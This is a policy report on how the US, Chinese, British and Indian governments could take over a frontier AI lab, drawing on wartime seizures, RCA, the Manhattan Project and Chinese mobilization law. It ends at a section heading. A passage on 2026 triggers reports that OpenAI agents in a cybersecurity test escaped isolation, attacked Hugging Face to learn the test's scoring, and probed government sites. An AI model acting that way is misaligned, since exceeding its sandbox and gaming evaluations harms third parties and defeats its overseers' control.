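Even during World War II, the government could not order civilians to do a job. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would have allowed this, but Congress never passed one. *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official Army history, discusses how officials instead used the draft and plant seizure to enforce their manpower policies. Under the draft, a man who quit an essential job could lose his exemption from military service.

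The United States no longer drafts anyone, so a president would have less power over Norwood's researchers than Roosevelt had over the strikers in Inglewood. Reviving the draft would not help much, since many of the researchers are foreign citizens who could leave the country.

The seizures also had a political cost. The historian Mark Wilson, who studied business and military records for his book *Destructive Creation*, found that many executives resented wartime regulation even while they cooperated with the government (UNC Charlotte, *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, 2017). Industry responded with a publicity campaign that praised its own contribution to the war and dismissed the public sector's. The picture of two soldiers carrying the elderly Avery suited that campaign. A government that seized a popular AI company could expect similar publicity,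 and the company would have far better means of reaching the public than Avery did.

### The Navy, General Electric and the lead in radio

During the First World War, American officials had seen the drawbacks of depending on another country for communications. Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and its censors could delay American messages. According to Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, many Americans believed that Britain also passed trade information from these messages to its own companies, although conclusive evidence was hard to find. Walter Rogers, who advised Wilson on communications, recommended that every country nationalize its radio facilities.

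Radio offered a way around the cables. But the main American operator, American Marconi, was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. The Navy took control of all radio stations on April 7, 1917, the day after the United States declared war (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). A 1912 law let the president use private stations in wartime if he compensated the owners.

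#### Control during the war

The Navy found that no manufacturer held enough patents to build the equipment the Navy wanted. The government therefore accepted liability for any patents its suppliers infringed, so companies could use each other's inventions without waiting for a license. Patent owners could seek payment from the government after the war.

This wartime arrangement was a cheap way to combine the knowledge of several firms without buying any of them, though it would do little to spread an AI lab's unpatented methods. After it ended with the war, no one could legally make vacuum tubes, which later radios depended on, without an agreement between several patent owners.

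Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the Navy, wanted permanent public ownership of radio. In 1918 the Navy bought the stations of Federal Telegraph, an American company, for $1.6 million, according to *Federal Telegraph Company*. It then bought American Marconi's coastal stations, but not its four high-power stations. The New York Herald (1918) reported that the purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111.

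Daniels had not obtained Congress's consent. A congressman accused him of using government money to buy what a House committee had refused to authorize. The Republicans won both chambers in November 1918, and in January the committee unanimously shelved Daniels's bill for a Navy monopoly. By then the Navy owned nearly all the coastal stations, but without a new law it could not stop Marconi from building more.

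#### The alternator

General Electric had meanwhile developed the Alexanderson alternator, a large machine that produced continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross the Atlantic reliably. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it. After the war, Marconi offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, and when General Electric asked for royalties instead, Marconi offered another $1 million toward development costs.

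The Navy had no clear power to forbid General Electric's sale to Marconi, so it asked the company not to go ahead. On April 4, 1919, Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, asked the company to talk to his department before reaching any final agreement. Three days later, two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, went to New York to meet Owen Young, one of the company's directors. Bullard told Young that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. By the end of the second day, the directors had voted to stop negotiating with Marconi.

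Nobody can be sure how far Wilson himself was involved. Howeth notes that nobody scrutinized Wilson's role until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead, and accounts of the meetings differ. In any case, the directors gave up several million dollars without a legal order or a payment, which suggests that appeals to patriotism from a large customer can be quite effective.

General Electric now had no buyer for its expensive machine. Young and the two officers agreed that the company should start its own international radio service, and the Navy helped draft a charter that included a promise to seek a monopoly for it from Congress. Daniels would not sign because he still preferred public ownership and wanted to consult his colleagues before supporting a private monopoly. General Electric went ahead without him. In September it bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi, whose owners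 feared that Congress would ban foreign control of American stations anyway. On October 17 it founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA).

RCA's directors and officers all had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of the stock. The company invited the government to send a naval officer to its meetings. Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings from January 1920 onward, but he could only present the government's views.

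The staff of American Marconi moved to RCA together, and the only change they noticed was the company name on their paychecks. This would be a good model for a government that wanted to transfer Norwood's team to a new owner with as little delay as possible.

#### What the Navy got

The lead in long-distance radio stayed in American hands, but RCA and its partners, not the state, decided what to build, held the patents and kept the profits. The Navy soon regretted how little control it had. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio services, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 that a few people at RCA were determined to have a monopoly. Young asked him to be patient, and RCA did not relax its sales policy until 1922. A decade later, RCA's corporate owners agreed to give up their shares to settle an antitrust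 suit, according to doc.surf's *RCA Corporation*.

The Navy helped remove RCA's foreign competitor before securing any agreement on how RCA would treat its American competitors. Officials who help a lab today, such as by blocking its sale to a foreign buyer or giving it more chips, would do better to get their conditions in writing first.

The alternator was also a poor basis for national policy, because transmitters based on vacuum tubes overtook it within a few years. RCA survived that change because it had collected a broad set of patents and kept its engineers. A government that took only Norwood's current weights would be as vulnerable to the next technical change as a company that owned only the alternators.

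### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, in which the Army built the first atomic bombs, began in 1942 and had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. That is about $37 billion at today's prices, or about a year of Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI at full capacity. Nearly all the money went into plants for producing uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 percent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs.

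The government owned the plants and hired companies to build and run them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Union Carbide ran one uranium plant and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, ran another. The University of California managed Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves directed the project for the Army. Wartime laws let officials sign contracts without competitive bids, and most members of Congress did not know what they were funding.

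The contractors also improved the designs they were given. Scientists in Chicago had designed the first large Hanford reactor with about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers insisted on space for about 2,000, which some of the scientists considered excessive. When the reactor started in September 1944, it shut itself down within hours because one of its waste products was absorbing the neutrons it needed. The extra channels let the operators add enough fuel to overcome the problem. Without them, the Army might have waited many more months for plutonium. DuPont had never built a reactor, but it had long experience with chemical plants that did not work as designed. Officials who took over Norwood would want its engineers with that kind of experience even more than its designs.

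DuPont worked at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiting from the First World War. It also asked the government to protect it against the project's unusual risks, and it left in 1946. A company could accept such terms for a job outside its normal business, but Norwood's shareholders could not, because the AI project would be their company's whole business.

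The Army handed the Manhattan Project to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the start of 1947. By then, many of the leading scientists had gone back to their universities. The government kept the plants, the bombs and the secrecy rules, but it had to rebuild its main weapons laboratory with new people. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the project.

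#### Creating a capability and absorbing one

One objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model for AI is that it absorbed hardly any existing industry. In 1942 no company could make an atomic bomb or had customers for plutonium. The government did not have to compensate a lab's owners, persuade its rivals to merge or keep its paying users happy. It started with a theory, an empty site and a small amount of laboratory work, most of it at universities that already had federal contracts.

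Supporters of a national AI project could answer that they also want to create something new. If superintelligence does not exist yet, a project to build it would resemble Groves's task more than a seizure would. That is a fair point about the goal, but the project would still have to start with private companies, because they hold the researchers, methods and chips. A government that started from an empty site would spend years catching up with them. The precedent is therefore most useful for questions that come after a takeover, such as how to contract out the work, and much less useful for deciding how to carry one out.

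### Synthetic rubber

The synthetic rubber program resembles a merger of labs more closely, because competing companies had to share what they knew. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber supply. The army needed rubber for tires, and American companies had made only a few hundred tons of general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941.

Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tire makers had agreed in December 1941, under the supervision of a federal agency, to share their patents and technical information. Goodwill was not the only reason. Standard Oil held important rights through an old agreement with the German chemical company IG Farben, and the Justice Department was pursuing it for antitrust violations. Standard Oil settled the case in March 1942 by agreeing to license its rubber patents without royalties for the rest of the war.

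A federal lending agency then built about 50 plants for around $700 million. Private companies leased them for a token rent and ran them for a fee, and the government bought the rubber. All the plants used the same recipe, so one plant's product could replace another's.

Synthetic rubber output was about 4,000 tons in 1942, when most of the plants were still under construction and officials were arguing over whether to make it from petroleum or grain alcohol. It passed 180,000 tons in 1943 and 700,000 tons in 1945. The government sold most of the plants to private companies in 1955, ten years after the war ended.

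The rubber program seems to be the most encouraging precedent for a merged project. The companies pooled their knowledge without moving their researchers to one site or giving up their independence, and the country got the rubber it needed in about two years. However, tire makers could share a recipe for rubber and still compete on the products they made from it, whereas a lab that shares its training methods gives away the main thing that distinguishes its product. The program also needed only one good recipe, which the companies mostly had by 1942. A frontier lab has to keep finding better methods, and it has less reason to look for them if it must give each discovery to its rivals.

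### Comparing the cases with a frontier lab

The table sets the historical cases beside a lab like Norwood.

| Case | Who held the knowledge | Who paid | Commercial market | Staff | Legal basis | How control ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Railroad managers and workers | Shippers and passengers; the Treasury covered losses | Large, and it continued | Mostly stayed in their jobs | 1916 Army funding law, then a 1918 act | Congress returned the lines |
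| North American Aviation, 1941 | The company | The military, as customer | Small beside military orders | Returned within days | The president's claimed constitutional powers | The Army left after three weeks |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–1945 | The company | Mainly its customers | Large, and it continued | Returned to work | War Labor Disputes Act | The government returned the company twice |
| Radio, 1917–1920 | General Electric, Marconi and other patent owners | The Navy for stations; investors for RCA | Small but growing | Marconi's staff moved to RCA together | 1912 radio law; only persuasion for RCA | The stations went back to private use in 1920; RCA stayed private |
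| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Universities, then contractors as well | The Treasury | None | Many scientists left after the war | Wartime contracting powers | A civilian agency took over |
| Synthetic rubber, 1941–1955 | Oil and tire companies | The Treasury | Large, but under rationing | Stayed with their employers | Federal lending powers and contracts | The government sold the plants |
| Frontier lab | Its researchers, and partly its records | Investors and customers | Large and worldwide | Able to leave, and often rich | Defense Production Act orders and narrow seizure laws, none tested on a lab | Unknown |

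The historical cases are a good guide to choosing managers. In the takeovers that went smoothly, officials changed who gave the orders at the top and left nearly everyone else alone. At Brewster, they replaced the managers and still did not get their aircraft. The smooth takeovers suggest that a transfer would lose little time, perhaps weeks, if Norwood's staff accept the new arrangement and can keep working in the same offices.

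These cases provide much weaker evidence about mergers. Nobody combined the research teams of several railroads or aircraft makers. The rubber companies shared recipes but kept their scientists at their own companies, and the Manhattan Project brought together people who had mostly not been commercial rivals. So these cases do not contradict the nine-month estimate for merging labs that must adopt each other's software and wait for clearances.

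A government taking over an AI lab would also have less time than wartime planners had. Two years of federal control did little harm to the value of a railroad line, and the rubber program could spend most of 1942 building plants because the Allies had a stockpile to use in the meantime. Norwood's lead is six months, so a delay that those planners would have considered normal could use up all of it.

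A short seizure of Norwood would also be harder to undo than the one at Inglewood. The Army gave up the factory when it left, but officials could return Norwood and keep a copy of its model weights.

Whether the staff would stay is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. Most railroad workers and aircraft builders needed their wages, and during both wars nearly everyone wanted their country to win. Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists worked long hours in remote places because they believed Germany might build the bomb first. Some of Norwood's researchers might fear a foreign rival in the same way. Others object to military work or have enough money to retire, and without a war they would be under much less pressure to stay.

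Congress's behavior may be more predictable. It returned the railroads, refused Daniels the radio monopoly he wanted and never made plant seizure a normal power in peacetime. But it kept the atomic program, which had no previous owner, and held on to the rubber plants for a decade. A president who takes over a lab in an emergency should therefore expect its owners, backed by lobbyists and voters, to press hard for its return. The pressure would be weaker if officials had built a new project with public money, because Congress would have nobody to return it to.

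## How China and other states could take over a lab

The Chinese government would face fewer obstacles to taking over a lab than an American president, who has to deal with Congress, the courts and shareholders. It can already demand information from companies, influence their decisions and keep their staff in the country. But in publicly known cases, officials have mostly tried to stop technology and researchers from leaving China. There is much less evidence that they decide which models labs train.

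### Laws on intelligence and mobilization

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 says intelligence agencies may ask any relevant organization or citizen for "necessary support, assistance or cooperation," according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. The agencies' purposes include supporting Communist Party rule and the state's economic and social interests, according to the Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*. A request about AI could easily fit those purposes. If Norwood were Chinese, an agency could ask for its user records, its training methods and perhaps a copy of its weights. The law lets the state obtain information, but it doesn't transfer shares or let an agency decide which model Norwood builds next.

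A lab can lose foreign customers over this law even if no Chinese agency ever uses it. American officials banned DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, from federal agencies, citing its servers in China and the chance that Beijing would obtain sensitive data (Chan 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

The National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state take property as well as information. The original 2010 law required everyone to accept "the requisition of civilian resources" during a mobilization, according to SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test*. China's legislature revised the law in August 2026, and the new version took effect on October 1. The new text, published on the Communist Party website 党建网 as *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), lets the legislature's standing committee order a mobilization when something threatens the country's sovereignty,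 unity, territory, security or "development interests." In an urgent case, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for the committee, while reporting to it at the same time.

The law does not define "development interests", a new ground for mobilization. Hung Pu-chao, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks it could include technology and supply chains, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國新版《國防動員法》將生效 台灣應該擔心嗎？* (2026). A government that feared falling far behind in AI might therefore mobilize without a war.

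During a mobilization, companies that supply technology, data or software for military research must put that work first, much as an American company must fill a rated order first. If official stockpiles are not enough, local governments can also borrow civilian property (requisition) or take it permanently (expropriation). The 2010 law allowed only requisition. The state can also control telecommunications and information networks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍* (2026). It could therefore decide who can use a model without taking over the company that made it.

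A data center clearly counts as property that officials can take. Model weights are less certain, but China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) lists "other properties" alongside equipment, facilities and premises, and that term is broad enough to include weights. Owners can claim fair compensation for direct economic losses. If officials expropriated a data center worth $2 billion and the lab then lost customers worth $10 billion, the lab would have a good claim for the data center but probably a weak one for the lost customers.

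Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, claims in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) that the revision explicitly covers AI, but the article it cites mentions only advanced technologies. The duty to answer official surveys of mobilization resources may matter more to a lab, because it applies in peacetime. Officials could use it to find out how many chips a lab has long before they take any.

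### Influence inside companies

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members. In state-owned firms, these organizations help decide major questions. In private firms, their formal role is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law. This gives the party information and a way to influence managers, but no formal power to overrule them. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a party organization influences a particular decision.

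Special management shares give the state a formal role in a company's decisions. In 2021 a company backed by state funds bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains frontier models. The stake came with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors. Like the American government's golden share in U.S. Steel, it gave the state far more control than ownership. But the subsidiary held licenses for ByteDance's domestic news and video services, so officials may have wanted influence over content more than over AI research.

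Export controls restrict where technology can go. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export license. This gave Beijing a veto over any foreign sale that included TikTok's algorithm, though ByteDance still owned the algorithm and could use it in China.

### What officials have done so far

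Some of the actions of 2025 and 2026 are on the official record, but others are known only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Subject | Official acts | Reports based on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of Manus to Meta | An investigation in January 2026 and an order to undo the sale in April | A ban on two founders leaving China |
| Travel by AI staff | None announced | DeepSeek staff gave up their passports; leading staff at several firms need approval for foreign trips |
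| Choice of chips | The internet regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip in July 2025 | Officials urged DeepSeek to use Huawei chips and told companies to stop buying one Nvidia model |
| Pooling of labs' computing power | None known | None known |

#### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research for its user. It built the agent on other companies' models, so it isn't a frontier lab. It started in China, but in July 2025 it closed its offices there and then moved its operations to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

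On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the AI startup Manus and told the parties to withdraw from Meta's acquisition, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The commission acted under a foreign investment review system that took effect in 2021, as The Standard's *Blocking of Meta's AI startup buy raises risk* explains. It has since set up a department for defense mobilization, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸大修「國防動員法」 國家發改委增設「國防動員綜合司」* (2026).

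Meta and Manus undid their deal after China's order. By June 12 Meta had cut its operational and data ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. On August 11 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). A person briefed on the order had told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

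The reported ban on the founders' travel may help explain why an order from Beijing worked on a company in Singapore. Five people told reporters that regulators had summoned chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing in March and later barred them from leaving the country. Meta also had a reason to comply, since Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year. The order barred Meta from owning Manus but did not give the company to the state.

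#### Travel by researchers

In March 2025, The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* reported that DeepSeek employees who worked on models had to surrender their passports. It was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies were requiring some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad (reprinted in The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose them by their importance to the country as well as their rank.

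In September, Bloomberg reported that the rule now covered the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). No official has confirmed the reports. They are consistent enough that some restriction is likely, but two of the three come from the same news agency, and nobody has published the number of people affected.

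DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the Chinese government can download them like anyone else. Its researchers are harder to replace, which may be why officials seem to care so much about where they travel. Travel restrictions keep researchers in China, but can't make them work well or stop them from resigning.

#### Chips and computing power

The reports about chips come closest to showing officials shaping a lab's training. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that, after DeepSeek's success that January, officials had encouraged it to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had to delay its next model. If that is right, the government delayed China's best-known lab to help a Chinese chipmaker.

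The next month the newspaper reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing refuses to let companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own." His remark is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the earlier reports.

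*AI 2027* describes a fictional pooling of Chinese labs, but there seems to be no public case of Beijing making private labs pool their chips. Beijing plans a national network that would sell spare computing capacity, but a lab that bought time on it would still choose its own training runs.

### Comparing the Chinese and American routes

A lab has much less chance of stopping the government in a Chinese court than in an American one. China's Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. American courts also cannot review a president's decision to block a foreign purchase, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) that a company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to answer it.

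The difference is larger when a government acts against its own country's labs. In the US, Anthropic won an injunction less than three weeks after it sued. Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but courts are barred from hearing cases about acts of state such as national defense, and a mobilization would probably count as one.

Founders also have reason to avoid a public fight. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks officials had stopped a stock market listing that would have raised more than $30 billion for his payments company, Ant Group. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, though the government had not bought his shares or seized the company.

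Chinese orders can take effect more slowly than American ones. The June export directive led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline almost at once. The Manus investigation took more than three months to produce an order, and the companies needed another three and a half months to carry it out. But a Chinese order is more likely to last, because a company has little hope of reversing it.

That makes Chinese labs riskier for their founders and investors. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a report that the AI developers ByteDance, Moonshot AI and StepFun now need government approval to take American money. Duncan Clark, a consultant who advised Alibaba early on, concluded from the Manus case that "if you start in China, you stay in China." An ambitious founder could respond by starting the company outside China.

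Researchers may make the same choice. Bloomberg warned that engineers who want international careers might leave earlier, before they become important enough for the travel list. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that China had done well at attracting its experts home, but that their returns might now be "one way journeys." The travel limits probably help China keep its current lead researchers but reduce the number of good ones it will recruit later. A government that expected a fast takeoff within two years might accept that trade-off, but it would be a bad one if progress took decades.

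### Britain and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review deals that give someone control over a company, or over assets such as source code. They can block a deal, undo it or attach conditions. The law covers technology licences as well as share purchases. In July 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

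The act applies only when someone gains control. Ministers can't review deals completed before November 12, 2020, so they can't use the act to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind or take the lab. They could intervene if Alphabet tried to sell DeepMind, for example by requiring the buyer to keep the lab's research in Britain. Stopping Alphabet from moving new model weights to California would be harder, because ministers would have to show that Alphabet was gaining control over something its subsidiary already held.

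In a grave emergency, British ministers could make regulations to requisition property under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Even then, Britain would get DeepMind's offices and any machines in the country, while Alphabet would keep its data centers abroad. The American government could also cut off DeepMind's foreign staff in London from models held in the United States, as it did to Anthropic's foreign employees in June. Britain could disrupt Google DeepMind's work, but it could hardly take over the lead without American cooperation.

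### India and Sarvam AI

India's government has considered taking a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that builds models for Indian languages. It would receive the shares in return for computing subsidies, not cash, through the IndiaAI Mission, a national program that already covers up to 40 percent of selected companies' computing costs, according to Raj in *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions*. A funding round valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*, so the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

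The original report in The Economic Times relied on an unnamed official. Das reports in *Sarvam open to govt owning stake in frontier model firms* that one of Sarvam's founders said in July the company was open to government ownership, but neither side appears to have announced a deal. Kalash thinks the principle matters more than the size of the stake, because other governments that supply computing power could ask for shares too.

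The software entrepreneur Harish Mehta argues in Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* that a small government shareholding would do nothing to keep researchers, who take much of a model's value with them when they change companies. India's government has more influence through the 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips it has allocated to Sarvam, because the company would struggle to train its next model if officials gave those chips to someone else.

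## What would trigger a takeover

Neither the American nor the Chinese government had taken over a leading lab by early December 2026, although both have ways to do it. Officials also need a reason. Before taking over Norwood, they would have to weigh the harm a takeover would prevent against the money it would cost and the progress and political support it would lose.

### The decision as a comparison

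A takeover is worthwhile when

e × H > C + D + P

H is the expected harm of leaving the lab private, and e is the share of that harm a takeover would prevent. C is the government's financial loss, D is the value of the progress lost in the transfer, and P is the political harm to the government. C is smaller than the compensation because the government gets a company in return.

Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that Norwood's next model will cause a disaster costing $20 trillion, so the expected harm, H, is $1 trillion. A takeover would prevent 90 percent of that harm, or $900 billion. Suppose also that C is $300 billion, D is $250 billion and avoiding the political damage is worth $100 billion to the president. The total cost is then $650 billion, which is less than the harm prevented, so the takeover passes the test.

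Officials could instead send inspectors and demand the power to stop a release. Suppose this would prevent 60 percent of the harm and cost $50 billion. These figures are invented to show how the two options compare as the danger grows. Nobody can reliably estimate the dollar value of a president's popularity.

| Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Net benefit of oversight | Net benefit of takeover |
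|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $400 billion | $190 billion | –$290 billion |
| 5 percent | $1,000 billion | $550 billion | $250 billion |
| 10 percent | $2,000 billion | $1,150 billion | $1,150 billion |
| 15 percent | $3,000 billion | $1,750 billion | $2,050 billion |

A takeover is better than doing nothing once the chance of disaster passes about 3.6 percent, but it is better than oversight only above 10 percent. An event that seems to justify a takeover may therefore lead a sensible government only to oversight. Events can also strengthen the case for a takeover by showing that oversight fails. If inspectors turned out to prevent only 20 percent of the harm, the threshold for choosing a takeover over oversight would fall from 10 percent to about 4.3 percent.

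### Triggers that raise the expected harm

If Norwood trained a model that could shut down an enemy's power grid, officials would want access to it and would worry about who else might use it. A rated order could give them access, and an export directive or secrecy rules could keep others out. Owning Norwood would add little, since the model would already exist.

The most important capability, AI that speeds up AI research, might not alarm officials in time. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a workshop where forecasters and policy experts considered a system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants thought the government might act too late because progress could be rapid and nothing about such a system would grab attention. A tenfold speedup in research is harder to demonstrate than a new weapon, and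 most officials might mistake it for normal progress at a successful lab.

A serious accident could be the most powerful trigger because it would raise officials' estimate of the danger and weaken voters' objections to drastic measures. Lost progress might also stop counting against a takeover, since many people would want the lab to slow down. But the natural response would be to give the government power to stop training and releases, or temporary possession of the lab, rather than permanent ownership. Ackerman, a scathing critic of the industry, writes in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks regulators should block a model's release if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

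Theft of Norwood's weights would strengthen the case for secrecy rules and government help with security. It would give officials a strong reason to doubt that the lab could protect its next model, but seizing the lab would not recover the stolen one. A takeover would also become riskier because Norwood would now be level with the thief, so a transfer that delayed its work by nine months would leave it nine months behind.

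War, or a foreign rival that was catching up, would strengthen the case for a takeover in some ways and weaken it in others. Officials would fear losing more, and a war would make more seizure laws available and strong measures easier to defend. But lost progress would also do more harm. If Norwood's lead had shrunk from six months to two, the same nine-month transfer would put it seven months behind, unless pooling with other labs made up some of the loss. This favors arrangements that leave Norwood's team alone, such as a prime contract that lets it use its rivals' chips. The workshop's participants still considered the military threat from China a major reason for the government to start its own project.

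When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, officials could exclude it because its competitors sold something similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that one market's prediction of Anthropic's value at listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation, then recovered within a day or two. If Norwood were the only possible supplier, officials would probably start with a Defense Production Act order. If Norwood disobeyed, they could try the seizure laws that apply only after a company refuses an order.

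### Triggers that make a takeover cheaper

Financial collapse is the trigger that most clearly favors government ownership. If Norwood ran out of money, its owners might ask the government to take it over, the price would be low, and the president could call it a rescue. The danger would also rise somewhat, because creditors might try to sell the weights and foreign labs could hire the staff. In 2009 the U.S. government took about 61 percent of General Motors as part of its rescue, and sold its last shares in 2013. Schneier on Security has argued for nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them.

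A lab would be harder to rescue than a carmaker. General Motors still had its factories after its shares became worthless, but if Norwood's shares had become worthless, its researchers would have lost much of their reason to stay. A government that wanted the lab's lead would have to step in before bankruptcy, when the price would be higher and the need less obvious.

Public anger over jobs lowers the political risk of a takeover, which might even win votes. But the anger does not make the lab more dangerous to national security, and a state-owned Norwood would automate the same jobs unless officials told it to stop. Anger over jobs therefore favors measures that share the money, such as OpenAI's offer of 5 percent or Sanders's tax paid in stock. Labs may welcome the milder versions, because the largest AI firms face what Kalash calls a legitimacy crisis.

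### How the triggers fared in 2026

In the gravest known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on July 11–13. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and should have been isolated. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents also probed U.S. government websites over the summer.

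In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the highest for cyber danger in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. In November Anthropic disclosed its models' attack on encryption. Ya Libnan reported that cryptographers then formed an emergency review group.

| Trigger | What happened in 2026 | What the government did |
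|---|---|---|
| Military capability | OpenAI rated Astra Critical; Claude found an impractical attack on encryption | Restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June; no similar public order for Astra |
| Serious accident | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and probed government sites; no known deaths | Signed a voluntary accord with the labs and set up a task force |
| Theft of weights | No publicly confirmed theft of a leading lab's weights by a foreign state | Set up a Justice Department task force that covers misuse by foreign states |
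| War or a closing rival | A conflict with Iran, which has no frontier lab; Chinese models stayed a few months behind | Did not start a merged project |
| Refusal to supply the military | Anthropic kept two limits on military use | Threatened compulsion, then excluded the company |
| Financial collapse | Did not happen; investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $1 trillion each | No rescue needed |
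| Public anger over jobs | Voters showed their dislike of AI in November, though not only over jobs | Discussed public shareholdings; Trump tried to rename the technology |

### The official response

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding," according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

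Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to the president and his chief of staff and is meant to keep America ahead in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton must also develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats," according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI.

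Two of the Force's members have already helped act against Anthropic. Emil Michael wrote the memo behind the Pentagon's designation of the company, and Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, which blocked Claude on the day of the ban. Another member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission. An official there confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

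The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation." It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, so it could investigate a theft of model weights, but its mandate does not extend to running a lab.

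None of these measures gave the government a lab's model weights or let officials decide what a lab trains. By November 30, eleven weeks after Amodei published his first call to pace frontier AI development, Congress had passed no new law. Amodei renewed his call that day, and Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

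### Why the response stopped at oversight

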